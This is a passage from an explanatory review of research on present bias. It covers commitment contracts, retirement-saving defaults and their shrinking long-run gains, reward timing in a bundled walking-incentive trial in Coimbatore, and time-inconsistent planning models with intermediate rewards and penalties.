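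An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (2014), reports strong demand for self-set deadlines among students who had to complete tasks by a fixed date. But the deadlines did not reliably help, according to figures that John compiled from a later version. With one task, 31 percent of the students who could set an earlier deadline did so. Of all the students who had that choice, 57 percent finished on time, compared with 46 percent of those without it. With three tasks, 48 percent set a deadline for the first, but only 37 percent of those with the choice finished on time, compared with 47 percent of those without it. Students who missed a self-set deadline could not submit late and lost the $15 to $20 payment for the task.

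Deadlines imposed by someone else can also do harm. Kaur and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment in which Burger, Charness and Lynham paid students to study and found that deadlines lowered performance. Students clearly want deadlines, but there is much less evidence that deadlines help them finish.

### Contracts that people broke

John tested her model with another bank on Mindanao. All 913 participants made a savings plan for a coming expense, such as school fees, and could open an ordinary account. The bank offered half of them, chosen at random, an account that made the plan binding. Those who opened it had to deposit a fixed sum every week or fortnight and, if they fell behind, pay charity a penalty they had set themselves. The bank offered another quarter of the participants a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested.

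By their goal dates, about 130 days later, people offered the binding plan had saved an average of 429 pesos (about $10) more than people with neither offer. The offer of the locked account raised savings by only 148 pesos. Yet 55 percent of those who signed up for the binding plan broke it and paid 150 to 300 pesos, the equivalent of a day's wage.

Most savers either made every payment or stopped right after opening the account. If bad luck had caused the failures, they would have been spread over the whole period, as people fell ill or lost work at different times. John suggests that the savers who stopped had set their penalties too low. She also estimated how aware people were of their own bias by combining a measure of present bias with how tempted they said they felt. At a given level of bias, people who were more aware were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties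 and broke the contract less often. These results fit the model, although the measure of awareness is rough because it relies on survey answers.

The locked account had no penalty, but clients could still lose money. Seventy-nine percent never made another deposit after their first. Those among them who had set a target amount could not withdraw that deposit, and dormancy fees eventually used it up.

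People also lose money when they pay in advance. A prepaid visit to a doctor costs nothing on the day, when a present-biased patient would feel the price most, but the patient still has to make the trip and wait. In *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health* (2021), Bai and colleagues tested prepayment with people in India who had high blood pressure. Only about 14 percent paid in advance for check-ups, and two thirds of those who did never attended one, losing between 90 and 135 rupees. Similarly, in a study that Schilbach describes, members of Boston gyms on monthly contracts paid about $17 per visit when they could have paid $10 each time.

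The table converts take-up and follow-through rates, mostly from John's review of the literature, into outcomes for every 100 people who received an offer.

| Device | Declined | Signed and kept to it | Signed and did not | What keeping to it meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings, first trial | 72 | 14 | 14 | Making any second deposit |
| Locked savings, John's trial | 58 | 9 | 33 | Making any second deposit |
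| Savings in fixed instalments | 73 | 12 | 15 | Completing the plan |
| Smoking deposit | 89 | 4 | 7 | Passing the six-month test |
| Prepaid blood-pressure visits | 86 | 5 | 9 | Attending at least one visit |
| Promise to lock up a tax refund | 63 | 16 | 21 | Depositing the refund |

A person who breaks a contract is not always worse off for signing it. A smoker may cut down without quitting, and several in the trial told interviewers they had spent less on cigarettes. Smokers who failed had also made about 7 deposits on average, compared with 21 for those who passed, so they had less to lose.

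### Does signing up show that people know they are biased?

Researchers have often treated demand for a commitment device as evidence of sophistication. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) question this in *Who Chooses Commitment?*. In an experiment on gym attendance, they offered people contracts to go more and contracts to go less. About half of those who signed up to go more also signed up to go less, which makes little sense for someone trying to overcome a reluctance to exercise. Some people apparently sign because they misjudge an unfamiliar offer. When the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their own bias, demand for the contracts fell, as John's model predicts for people who learn that they would need a harsher penalty.

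The results for the Indian data-entry workers seem to point the other way, since those with the strongest payday pattern chose targets most often. Experience may explain the difference. The workers had tried the penalty contract before choosing it and faced the choice repeatedly, while most savers and smokers decided once, after a visit from a marketer. Take-up is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge when people have had a chance to learn how the contract affects them.

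Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, asks why people buy far less commitment than we would expect if present bias is common. Naivety is part of the answer, but even a sophisticated person may decline a commitment because it removes flexibility and often has costs of its own.

In the 10-and-15 example, present bias does harm only when the effort costs between 7.5 and 15. A contract that forced a person to make the effort every time would help in that range but leave her 1 worse off whenever the effort cost 16. A person whose costs vary widely from day to day may be better off with no contract, even if she fully understands her bias.

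Many people also have informal devices already. Bryan and colleagues list cutting up credit cards, taking only a fixed amount of cash on a night out and buying junk food in small packets. People who rely on such habits have less need for a formal contract.

Financial devices are also weak because a person who locks up some of her money can still borrow. Maxted (2025), in *Present Bias Unconstrained*, models people who save and borrow and have not reached their borrowing limit. He finds that present bias can greatly reduce their welfare, yet financial commitment devices such as assets that are hard to sell do little to help. He calls this the "present-bias dilemma". The result is theoretical and concerns spending, so it doesn't apply directly to contracts for smoking or work, which a person can't get around by borrowing. But it suggests that a locked account will help least when people have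 easy access to credit.

### Who gains and who loses?

People are most likely to benefit if they understand their own bias fairly well and can set a penalty large enough to change their behavior. The data-entry workers came closest to this after two months of practice. Partly naive people are the most likely to lose, because they sign up and then pay the penalty. Fully naive people don't sign up, so they neither gain nor lose.

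Offering a commitment device may also affect people who never use it. In the first savings trial, people offered the account were more likely a year later to say they regretted their spending. Few of them had used the account regularly, and Ashraf and colleagues think the regret may have come mainly from those who had not.

Low take-up limits the total effect of commitment contracts. The data-entry contracts raised output by 6 percent among workers who chose them, but by only about 2 percent across everyone who had the choice. In the smoking trial, only 11 percent of the smokers offered a contract signed it, so it could have helped at most 11 percent of them quit. Those who signed were also more motivated, as 74 percent had predicted that they would quit within six months, compared with 48 percent of those who declined.

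Persuading more people to sign commitment contracts might not help. The extra signers would probably be less determined than the first ones, and if John is right, many would choose penalties too small to work. John's model implies that a minimum penalty would protect some of them, either by deterring them from signing or by being large enough to make them follow through. If the minimum were still too small, people who signed and failed would lose more.

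## Is changing the default better than paying people to invest?

Changing the default raises retirement saving more cheaply than paying people to save, but the lasting gain is much smaller than economists first thought. A default is what happens if a person does nothing, so it also affects naive people, who don't sign up for commitment devices because they see no need for help.

Most of the evidence comes from American workplace pensions called 401(k) plans. The employer deducts a share of each paycheck and invests it for the worker's retirement, and many employers add a matching contribution. In an opt-in plan, new workers contribute nothing until they sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer starts the deductions at a preset rate, usually 3 to 6 percent of pay, and the worker can change the rate or stop. Automatic escalation then raises the rate, typically by one percentage point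 a year up to a cap, unless the worker declines.

### Why do people stay with the default?

In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had switched to automatic enrolment. Participation among workers in their first 3 to 15 months rose from 37 to 86 percent, according to a review by Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. Nearly two thirds of the workers enrolled this way had kept both the savings rate and the investments the company picked for them.

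Present bias can produce this result even when signing up is easy. Suppose filling in the form takes 10 units of effort, and the worker loses 1 unit in old age for each day she is outside the plan. Without present bias, her total burden is 10 if she enrols today and 11 if she enrols tomorrow, so she enrols today. With β at 0.888, the Berkeley estimate for effort, she counts tomorrow's total as 0.888 × 11, or about 9.8, so she waits. If she is naive about her bias, she waits again every day after that. A matching contribution that raised the daily loss to 1.2 would not change this, because 0.888 × 11.2 is still just under 10. Under automatic enrolment, she puts off leaving the plan instead, and for the same reason she would stay in a plan that was bad for her.

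Beshears and colleagues describe an employer that required every new worker to choose a savings rate by a deadline and later moved to an opt-in plan. Three months after hiring, participation was 28 percentage points higher under the required choice, and the opt-in plan took two and a half years to catch up. The required choice only stopped workers from postponing the decision, without enrolling anyone by default, so procrastination probably explains much of the difference.

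The effort of working out a plan also affects whether people save. At two large employers, a simplified form that let workers tick a box for a preselected rate and investment mix raised participation among non-savers by 10 to 20 percentage points. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. They attribute the default's effect largely to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans.

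Workers may also read the default rate as advice from their employer, though this is harder to test. In a 2019 draft of *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane examined 86 American firms that had raised their default rate and found that participation fell. If people stayed mainly because they took the default as advice, a higher rate should have encouraged more saving. The trouble of opting out explains this better. Someone who wants to save nothing may accept a 3 percent deduction to avoid that trouble, but opt out at 6 percent.

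Automatic escalation, which Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi tested in a 2004 study, relies on the difference between what people plan and what they do. A present-biased worker readily agrees to save more next year, just as she would plan to make the effort of 10 tomorrow. When next year comes, her savings rate rises unless she acts to stop it. Thaler and Benartzi found that workers who opted in raised their savings rates year after year. In a later study with Ehud Peleg, they reported that take-up rose from about 25 to about 85 percent when employers made escalation the default.

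### Subsidies against automatic contributions in Denmark

Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2014) compared payments with automatic saving in *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts*, using 41 million observations on the savings of the Danish population. They estimated that each dollar the government spent on subsidies for retirement accounts raised total saving by only 1 cent.

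About 85 percent of people were passive savers, who did not respond to subsidies but whose saving depended heavily on automatic contributions. The other 15 percent, the active savers, responded mostly by moving money they already had from taxable accounts into subsidized ones, so the subsidies mainly changed where they kept their savings. Active savers were also wealthier relative to their income, so they needed the help less.

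Automatic contributions did much better than the subsidy. According to Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, the Danish study estimated that people offset 30 percent of an increase in compulsory pension saving by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more. That leaves about 70 cents of new saving per dollar. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the subsidy is the government's money and the contribution is the worker's own pay. Compulsory saving is also a stronger measure than a default that people can leave.

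Large enough payments can still get people to join a savings plan. In the Afghan experiment, the default raised participation by 40 percentage points, and Blumenstock and colleagues calculate that a 50 percent match would have had the same effect. But the match costs the employer half of whatever workers save, while the default costs little. In the United States, Beshears and colleagues found that when an employer with automatic enrolment stopped matching contributions, participation fell by only 8 percentage points.

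### How the first estimates shrank

Participation rates show who is saving at a given employer, but not how much money they have when they retire. Choi and colleagues, several of whom pioneered research on defaults, tried to measure how much of the increase in saving lasted. They studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2003 and 2011, comparing 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

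For each worker, they calculated the steady savings rate that would have produced the same retirement balance at the end of the job. They assumed that people who left would behave the same way in every later job, under the same kind of plan. The table gives each policy's average gain, in percent of pay, as they added corrections one at a time.

| Calculation | Enrolment alone | Escalation added to enrolment | Both introduced together |
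|---|---|---|---|
| First year projected forward, assuming 85% accept escalation | – | 1.82 | 3.50 |
| First year projected forward, with actual acceptance | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Five years of actual behaviour | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| After subtracting forfeited employer contributions | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| After subtracting withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

For someone earning $50,000, the gain from enrolment falls from $1,100 to $310 a year. Choi and colleagues put the final escalation figure at 0.3 percent in the August 2024 version of their paper and 0.2 percent in the December revision.

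Opting out accounts for most of the fall in the escalation estimate. The 85 percent acceptance rate came mostly from data that ended before the first increase was due, so researchers could not see who opted out then. Across 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that only 43 percent of workers accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Acceptance is about 60 percent in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. When Choi and colleagues applied Vanguard's rates to their own firms, their estimate of the gain from escalation rose to 0.87 percent of pay, still less than half the first estimate.

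The next correction accounts for the comparison group, workers hired before automatic enrolment, who raised their savings rates over time. The gap narrowed at most firms. Many workers were less passive than earlier models had assumed. About half of those still at the automatic-enrolment firms after five years had changed their savings rate at least twice since their fourth month.

Job changes reduce the gain in several ways. Between 43 and 90 percent of new workers, depending on the firm, left within five years. At one firm, about a fifth had left before automatic enrolment took effect in the fourth month. Someone who moves to another firm with automatic escalation starts again at that firm's lowest rate. Leavers can also lose the employer's matching contributions, because at many firms these vest, or become the worker's property, only after a minimum period of employment. At four of the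 nine firms, anyone who left within three years lost the entire match. Accounting for unvested contributions lowers the estimated gain from automatic enrolment from 1.84 to 1.48 percent of pay.

Withdrawals cut it further, by more than half. People who leave a job can take their savings out as cash, though those under 59½ usually pay a 10 percent tax penalty on top of income tax. On average, 42 percent of the money left the retirement system this way. Employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 without the worker's consent and send a cheque, and workers took nearly all of that money as cash. Automatic enrolment creates many of these small accounts, so the share withdrawn was about 9 percentage points higher among workers hired under the new policies.

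Present bias may therefore lead workers to build up savings and later to withdraw them. It keeps workers from leaving the plan, but once they change jobs they can take the money now, while the benefits of keeping it saved are decades away. Withdrawing is not always a mistake, as Beshears and colleagues point out, because someone between jobs may badly need the cash.

In the final estimate, automatic enrolment still raises saving by 0.62 percent of pay, an increase of about a fifth over what workers at the same firms saved without it. Nine firms are a small sample, and the gains from enrolment alone ranged from 0.08 to 1.37 percent of pay. But the same losses appear in much larger groups. Choi and colleagues cite the pension administrator Alight, which found that among its 2 million participants, 40 percent of those who left their jobs cashed out their entire balance.

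### Do people save less elsewhere?

Even savings that stay in the account may replace other savings. Choukhmane tested this in Britain, where the government gradually required employers to enrol workers automatically, starting with the largest. Some workers moved from a firm already under the rule to a smaller one that still had an opt-in plan. He compared them with people who joined the same firm in the same year from employers not yet under the rule.

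The workers who had been automatically enrolled before were about 12 percentage points less likely to join the new plan, and their savings rate in it was lower by 0.35 percent of pay. Choukhmane checked these results by repeating the analysis as if the rule had started in each of seven earlier years. None of these earlier dates produced a comparable drop in participation. The 2010 date did produce a drop of 0.39 points in the savings rate, slightly larger than the real one, though it was not significant at the 5 percent level. The fall in participation is therefore the firmer finding, and it is evidence against the idea that automatic enrolment teaches people to save. According to Choi and colleagues, Choukhmane found no such reduction when the next employer also enrolled workers automatically.

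His published paper, *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025), uses data from more than 100 American plans and finds that automatic enrolment raises average savings only modestly after three years but makes them much less unequal. He estimates that changing a savings rate feels like a cost of about $250. Earlier studies had put the cost in the thousands, because they counted the matching contributions that non-savers lost but not their ability to save more later. In the 2019 draft, he projected these choices over a lifetime and found that automatic enrolment had almost no effect on most people's retirement wealth. The exception was the lowest earners, who are more likely to stay with the default because $250 is a larger share of their income.

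Some people also borrow more when they are enrolled automatically. Beshears and colleagues studied British employers with fewer than 30 workers, whose start dates for automatic enrolment the government had randomly assigned. Each month under the policy raised pension contributions by £32 to £38 and unsecured debt, such as credit-card balances, by £7. This extra debt offset about a fifth of the new saving. The workers also became more likely to have a mortgage, which adds both a debt and a house, and less likely to default on loans.

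An earlier study of civilian employees of the US Army found no statistically significant increase in most kinds of debt after four years. The British result lies within that study's margin of error, so the two are compatible. Choi and colleagues' final estimate does not subtract new borrowing, so the gain in workers' total wealth may be even smaller.

### The current rule in the United States

In the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022, Congress made automatic enrolment compulsory for most new workplace retirement plans. Higham (2026) explains in *New IRS retirement rules could boost savings by $1,900 a year* that plans started after December 29, 2022 must enrol eligible workers at between 3 and 10 percent of pay. The rate must then rise by at least one percentage point a year to at least 10 percent and at most 15 percent. Workers may opt out or choose another rate. Businesses that have fewer than 10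 employees or have operated for less than three years are exempt. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service published the final regulations in November 2026, and they apply to plan years beginning after December 31, 2027.

The Treasury expects the change to add an average of $1,900 a year to the savings of about 2.2 million people. This looks high compared with the gain of 0.81 percent of pay that Choi and colleagues found, at which a worker would have to earn about $235,000 to save an extra $1,900. The averages may differ because the Treasury may be counting only people whose saving changes. But workers who leave a job can still withdraw their money, and withdrawals were the largest single loss in the nine-firm study.

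Choi and colleagues suggest making savings from earlier jobs harder to withdraw, letting workers carry a high savings rate to their next employer, or tying the rate to age instead of time in the job. Restricting withdrawals would turn part of the default into a compulsory commitment device, and workers would lose flexibility as they do with other such devices.

### When does a default beat a payment?

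A default works best when someone else can make the investment for the person. An employer can automatically deduct 6 percent of a worker's pay, but nobody can study or exercise for her. A default can at most book the class or the appointment, and she still has to turn up. When each step takes fresh effort, paying people for that effort has an advantage that the evidence from pensions does not show.

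Defaults also suit people who already want to invest but keep putting it off. In a 2001 survey at a large American employer, 68 percent of workers said they were saving too little and 24 percent planned to save more soon, but only 3 percent did. But defaults do little for households with no spare cash, which have to cancel the deduction or borrow to replace the money. A default also lasts only while undoing it is harder than leaving it alone, and with a pension that ends when the worker changes jobs.

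Where those conditions hold, a default usually costs much less than a subsidy, because the payer doesn't have to reward people who would have invested anyway. But someone has to choose the level, and many people will stay there. Beshears and colleagues describe a company that raised its default savings rate from 3 to 6 percent, the lowest rate that earned the full employer match. Under the old default, 28 percent of workers with 15 to 24 months at the company were saving 3 percent and 24 percent were saving 6 percent. Under the new one, 4 percent were saving 3 percent and 49 percent were saving 6 percent. The lower default had evidently kept many workers from collecting the full match.

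A low default can reduce saving among people who would have saved more on their own, while a very high one leads people to switch to another rate. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (2023) reports that only a quarter of workers were still at that rate after a year. If workers' needs vary widely, an employer may do better to require each worker to choose a rate by a deadline.

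The best default level also depends on whether the policymaker accepts workers' own judgement of the future. In Choukhmane's 2019 model, a default near the rate that earns the full match is best if the policymaker is more patient than the workers or gives extra weight to people on low incomes. If the policymaker accepts workers' preferences and gives no extra weight to people on low incomes, an opt-in plan is better, because tax breaks and matching contributions already lead people to save too much for retirement. Setting a subsidy also requires judging what the investment is worth, but people can turn down a badly chosen subsidy by doing nothing, whereas they have to act to escape a badly chosen default.

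## How should rewards be timed for an impatient person?

Defaults can't make a person walk or study, so a payer has to motivate the effort every day. If people are impatient for money, the payer should pay them sooner. If they put off effort but don't mind waiting for pay, a time-bundled contract works better because working today raises their pay for later work. In a large trial with adults, bundling cut costs and faster payment made no difference. In school experiments, however, rewards delayed by a month didn't work.

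### Impatience over effort and over money

The same person can be impatient about work and patient about pay, as the Berkeley students were. *Designing Incentives for Impatient People* (Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker, 2024) therefore gives each person two discount factors, one for future effort and one for future pay. Under a daily rate, a person works today if today's pay, discounted for any wait, outweighs today's effort. Because that choice involves only today's effort, it makes no difference how heavily she discounts tomorrow's. Paying her sooner helps only if she discounts pay. To make use of her impatience over effort, a payer has to offer a deal that covers tomorrow's work as well as today's.

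### Two days of work for $15

Suppose a payer needs two days of work from someone whose effort costs her $10 a day. She counts tomorrow's effort at half its cost but doesn't discount money. If the payer offers a separate rate for each day, each rate has to reach $10, for a total of $20. If the payer instead offers one sum at the end of day two, on condition that she works both days, just over $15 is enough, because on day one she counts $10 for today's effort and $5 for tomorrow's. On day two the effort costs her the full $10, but she works again because one more day earns her the whole sum.

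A naive person accepts this contract too. On day one, she wrongly expects tomorrow's work to feel only as bad as losing $5, but she correctly expects to do it. She would have to foresee her own impatience to want a commitment device, but to accept this contract she only has to be impatient now. Aggarwal and colleagues prove in an online appendix that when people must work every day to earn the payment, those who discount future effort more heavily work at least as much as those who discount it less, whether they are naive or sophisticated.

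The proof doesn't cover every contract with a minimum. If someone has to work only two days out of seven, she can put both off, and a naive person may do so until it is too late. So the minimum has to be high enough to leave little room for delay.

A steep rise in cost can also make the contract fail. If the work costs $4 on day one and $16 on day two, a naive person counts the total as $4 + $8 = $12 and starts. On day two she refuses to do $16 of work for $15, so her first day's work earns her nothing. A sophisticated person would foresee this and not start.

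Even when the contract succeeds, the worker puts in $20 worth of effort for $15. If both days are weighted equally, she loses $5 unless the work also benefits her. This is easier to defend when the work is exercise than when the payer keeps the proceeds.

### The walking trial in Coimbatore

Aggarwal and colleagues tested bundling in Coimbatore, in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, with 3,192 adults who had diabetes or high blood sugar. The state government helped pay for the trial because it wanted a programme it could expand. For 12 weeks, participants in the paid groups wore pedometers and earned phone credit, usually 20 rupees (about $0.30), for each day they walked at least 10,000 steps.

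The main comparison group received this credit weekly, for every day on target. Others received credit only if they reached the target on a minimum number of days that week, either four or five. With a four-day minimum, someone who reached the target on three days earned nothing, and someone who reached it on five days earned 100 rupees. Further groups received the ordinary rate daily or monthly, or half the rate weekly. Another group wore pedometers without pay and reached the target on 29 percent of days.

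| Contract | People | Extra days on target, in percentage points | Share of target days that earned pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay for every day | 902 | 21.1 | 100% |
| Weekly pay with a four- or five-day minimum | 1,106 | 19.8 | 89% |
| Daily pay | 166 | 20.1 | 100% |
| Monthly pay | 164 | 17.7 | 100% |
| Weekly pay at half the rate | 66 | 13.7 | 100% |

People with a minimum walked about as much as people without one, and the difference of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance. But paying them cost less, because they earned nothing in weeks when they missed the minimum. The five-day minimum cut the cost of each day on target by about 15 percent, and the four-day minimum by about 10 percent. Halving the payment rate saved more per day but lost about a third of the extra walking.

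Impatience wasn't the only source of the saving, since people with a minimum lost pay for some days whether they were impatient or not. The researchers therefore compared people who scored above and below the median on a survey of impatience, which included statements like "I'm always saying: I'll do it tomorrow". Adding a minimum raised the share of days on target by about 3 percentage points among the more impatient and lowered it by about as much among the less impatient.

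The gap of 6 points fits the theory, but its margin of error runs from almost zero to 10 points. The researchers could not assign impatience at random, so impatient people may also have differed in other ways. The gap held when they adjusted for earlier walking, attitudes to risk, income and how often unexpected events disrupted people's days. It also appeared, with wide margins of error, among the people most likely to be naive, those who had not wanted the stricter contract when given a choice.

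A strict minimum could also discourage people partway through the week, because someone who needs five days and has already missed three can earn nothing more until the next week. The researchers found only small effects of this kind. At the end of the trial, people with a minimum were as keen as the others to continue. Paid participants kept up part of the extra walking after the payments stopped.

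People given pedometers but no pay reached the target on 29 percent of days, and people with ordinary weekly pay reached it on about 50 percent. So more than half of the target days under weekly pay would probably have happened anyway. Bundling lowers the price per target day, but the payer still pays for days that would have happened without pay.

### Does paying sooner help?

Daily, weekly and monthly payment produced about the same amount of walking, though the daily and monthly groups were small, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Aggarwal and colleagues also checked whether people walked more as payday approached, as the Indian data-entry workers had typed more. They didn't, and this test was precise enough to rule out even a small effect. The researchers gave everyone paid for walking a small test payment beforehand and a daily text confirming what they had earned,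 to try to separate the timing of pay from trust and feedback.

*The Behavioralist Goes to School* (Levitt, List and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments with thousands of primary and secondary pupils in and around Chicago. Just before a low-stakes test, researchers offered pupils a reward for beating an earlier score. Large rewards given straight after the test raised scores by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but the effect disappeared when pupils had to wait a month for the reward. Younger pupils also responded to trophies, which cost less than cash.

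Pupils heard about the rewards too late to study, so the rewards changed how hard they tried during the test, not what they knew. A month's wait might have put them off because they were impatient or because they doubted the reward would come.

The school result doesn't contradict the walking trial. The walkers were about 50 on average and earned phone credit, which many would have bought anyway. A child has fewer ways to bring a future reward forward. The walking trial also didn't test immediate payment, because even the daily credit arrived at one in the morning. In the Kenyan M-Pesa experiment, delaying payment until the end of the business day was enough to remove present bias over money. Shortening the delay from a month to a day may therefore achieve little, while shortening it from a day to a minute may still help people who are short of cash or very young.

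### A planner who changes course at every step

Most investments have several stages and more than one route to the end. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, represent such a project as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a stage of progress, and each arrow is a possible next step with a cost. The person receives a reward on reaching the final point.

At each point, the agent counts the cost of the next step in full and multiplies all later costs, and the reward, by β. It picks the route with the lowest total cost by this calculation, takes one step, and recalculates. If even the lowest total exceeds the discounted reward, it quits. The agent is naive, so it never expects to change its plan.

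In one of their examples, a student has three weeks to complete two small projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16, and her β is 0.5.

| Week | Do one project now | Put it off | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 6.5 | 1 + 0.5 × (4 + 4) = 5 | Waits, planning one project in each remaining week |
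| 2 | 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 | 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 | Waits, planning both projects for week 3 |
| 3 | Too late to pass with one | – | Faces a cost of 9 for a reward that looks like 8, and drops out |

Kleinberg and Oren use a deadline to get the student to finish both projects. If the instructor requires one project by the end of week 2, the student can no longer leave both until the end, so she does one in week 2 and the other in week 3.

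A reward along the way can do the same. Suppose the instructor offers a bonus worth 1.5 for handing in one project by the end of week 2. To the student, working in week 2 then looks like a net effort of 4 + 0.5 × (4 − 1.5) = 5.25, less than the 5.5 for waiting. In week 3, the second project takes 4 units of effort and the reward looks like 8, so she finishes. The instructor gives out 17.5 in total, and the student spends 9 units of effort. Without the bonus, the instructor would have to raise the final reward to 18 for her to pass, and she would still leave both projects to the last week and spend 11 units.

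The bonus works because it makes the better route more attractive relative to the others, whereas a larger final reward raises the value of every route equally. If there is only one route, an early reward can be useless. In another of their examples, the agent must take a step that costs 1 and then a step that costs 4 to earn a reward of 7. With β at 0.5, it starts, because it counts the later step as 2 and the reward as 3.5, and 1 + 2 is less than 3.5. It then quits, because the second step now counts as 4. Adding 1 to the final reward makes it finish. Paying that 1 after the first step doesn't, because the agent has already collected it when it faces the second. As in the walking contract, the money motivates the agent more if the agent hasn't earned it yet.

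### Splitting the work instead of adding a reward

Dividing a task into steps can also help more people finish for the same reward. Kleinberg and Oren consider a population whose β values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They show that when a task with cost c and reward r is divided as well as possible into k steps, the share who finish is (1 − c/r)^(1/k).

For the effort that costs 10 and returns 15, a third of people finish if they must do it in a single step. About 58 percent finish with two steps, and about 80 percent with five. The best two-step split has a cost of about 3.7 in the first step and 6.3 in the second. Everyone who takes the first step then takes the second, so nobody wastes effort.

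This result assumes that a person must take the next step now or give up. Someone with a β of 0.5 would take both steps under that condition. But if she can start tomorrow without penalty, she values starting today at only about 0.7 and planning to start tomorrow at 2.5, so she still procrastinates. Smaller steps therefore work best with a deadline for the first one.

### How hard is it to place the rewards?

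The instructor in the three-week course can find the right bonus by hand, but finding the right rewards for a large project with many routes may be practically impossible. Kleinberg and Oren left open how to place intermediate rewards so that the agent finishes and collects as little as possible. Albers and Kraft (2016), in *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents*, proved that deciding whether any placement works within a given budget is NP-complete whenever β is strictly between 0 and 1. No known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, no fast method can guarantee a payout within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible one either.

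A proposed placement of rewards is easy to check by following the agent through the graph. Finding a good placement is harder, because a reward at one point changes the agent's plans at every earlier point from which it can see the reward. When β is 1, the agent never changes its plan, and the best placement is a single reward at the finish, large enough to make the easiest route worthwhile.

The problem is hard even when the budget is zero, because some rewards motivate an agent who never collects them. In an example from Albers and Kraft, a family wants Alice to wash the car, which costs her 1. They promise her 10 if she also cleans her room, which costs her 6. Her β is one third, so the plan looks worthwhile because the cost of 1 now is less than a third of the net gain of 4 later. After washing the car, she faces a cost of 6 for a reward she now values at 3.3, so she gives up and the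 family gets a clean car without paying her. A payer can cheat present-biased people this way, deliberately or by mistake, so a fair scheme should reward only steps that people will reach.

Removing options, as a deadline does, is also hard to plan. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024) show in *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* that it is hard to find a small set of options whose removal ensures that the person does even one particular task. The problem is easier when every route is short and the payer removes only a few options.

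Penalties for leaving the chosen route are easier to design. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) gives a fast method for setting them that needs a final reward at most twice as large as the best possible penalty scheme would. The threat of a penalty may be enough to keep the agent on the route, so that it never incurs one. Albers and Kraft also prove that penalties can reduce the required reward by a factor of up to 1/β compared with removing options, so by up to half when β is 0.5. All these methods assume that the designer knows the agent's β and the cost of every step, but few employers or teachers know either.

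### An agent that ignores later pay

Bundling works because a person gives little weight to future effort, but it also requires her to care about future pay. In the two-day example, the smallest lump sum that gets her to work both days depends on how much weight she gives to future effort and to future pay.

| Worker | Weight on tomorrow's effort | Weight on tomorrow's pay | Lump sum at the end of day two | Total if each day's pay comes that day |
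|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient about both | 1 | 1 | $20 | $20 |
| Impatient about effort | 0.5 | 1 | $15 | $20 |
| Impatient about both | 0.5 | 0.5 | $30 | $20 |
| Ignores tomorrow's effort only | 0 | 1 | $10 | $20 |
| Ignores everything after today | 0 | 0 | No sum is enough | $20 |

The lump sum is cheaper when the weight on tomorrow's effort is less than twice the weight on tomorrow's pay, minus 1. Aggarwal and colleagues derive the same condition for people whose effort costs are the same every day. With the Berkeley averages of 0.888 for effort and 0.974 for money, the lump sum would be only about 3 percent cheaper. The savings are larger for people who are much more impatient about effort than about money.

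Someone who ignores everything after today refuses the bundled contract on day one, because the day's work costs her $10 and she gives no weight to the later payment, however large it is. Paying her $10 each day gets her to work, but the payer then has to cover the full cost of every day's effort.

Even that depends on the reward counting as part of the same step. In the graph model, an agent treats every reward as a future one, even one that arrives immediately after the step. Albers and Kraft note that an agent with β = 0 therefore takes only steps that cost nothing, wherever the rewards are placed. If each step's reward counts at once, as it does for an AI system trained with γ = 0, the payer can move the agent forward only by choosing which steps are worth taking and covering the cost of each one.

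## Is it better to reward inputs or outputs?

An input incentive rewards an activity, such as each book a pupil reads, and an output incentive rewards a result, such as a test score. Paying for inputs seems to work better for schoolchildren, who often don't know how to raise their scores, but the evidence comes mainly from one trial in India. The case for inputs is weaker for adults who understand their work.

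### The argument for each

The standard economic argument favours outputs. As Fryer (2010) explains in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, paying students to read books encourages one way of learning, while paying for scores lets each student choose the way that suits her best. Students presumably know more than the payer about how they learn, so leaving the choice to them should produce more learning for the money.

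The argument for rewarding outputs fails if students have only a vague idea of how to raise their scores, or if luck affects scores so much that effort doesn't seem worthwhile. Present bias adds another difficulty, because results come later than effort.

A person with β = 0.5 who has to decide today values a return of 15 the next day at 7.5, so if the effort costs her 10, a reward of just over 2.5 at the moment of effort is enough. If the payer instead offers a prize the next day for passing a test, and the effort raises her chance of passing from 30 to 70 percent, the prize has to exceed 12.5, because she counts it at half its value and the effort adds only 40 percentage points to her chance. She passes 70 percent of the time, so the prize costs the payer about 8.75 on average. If she wrongly believes that the effort adds only 10 points, the prize has to exceed 50.

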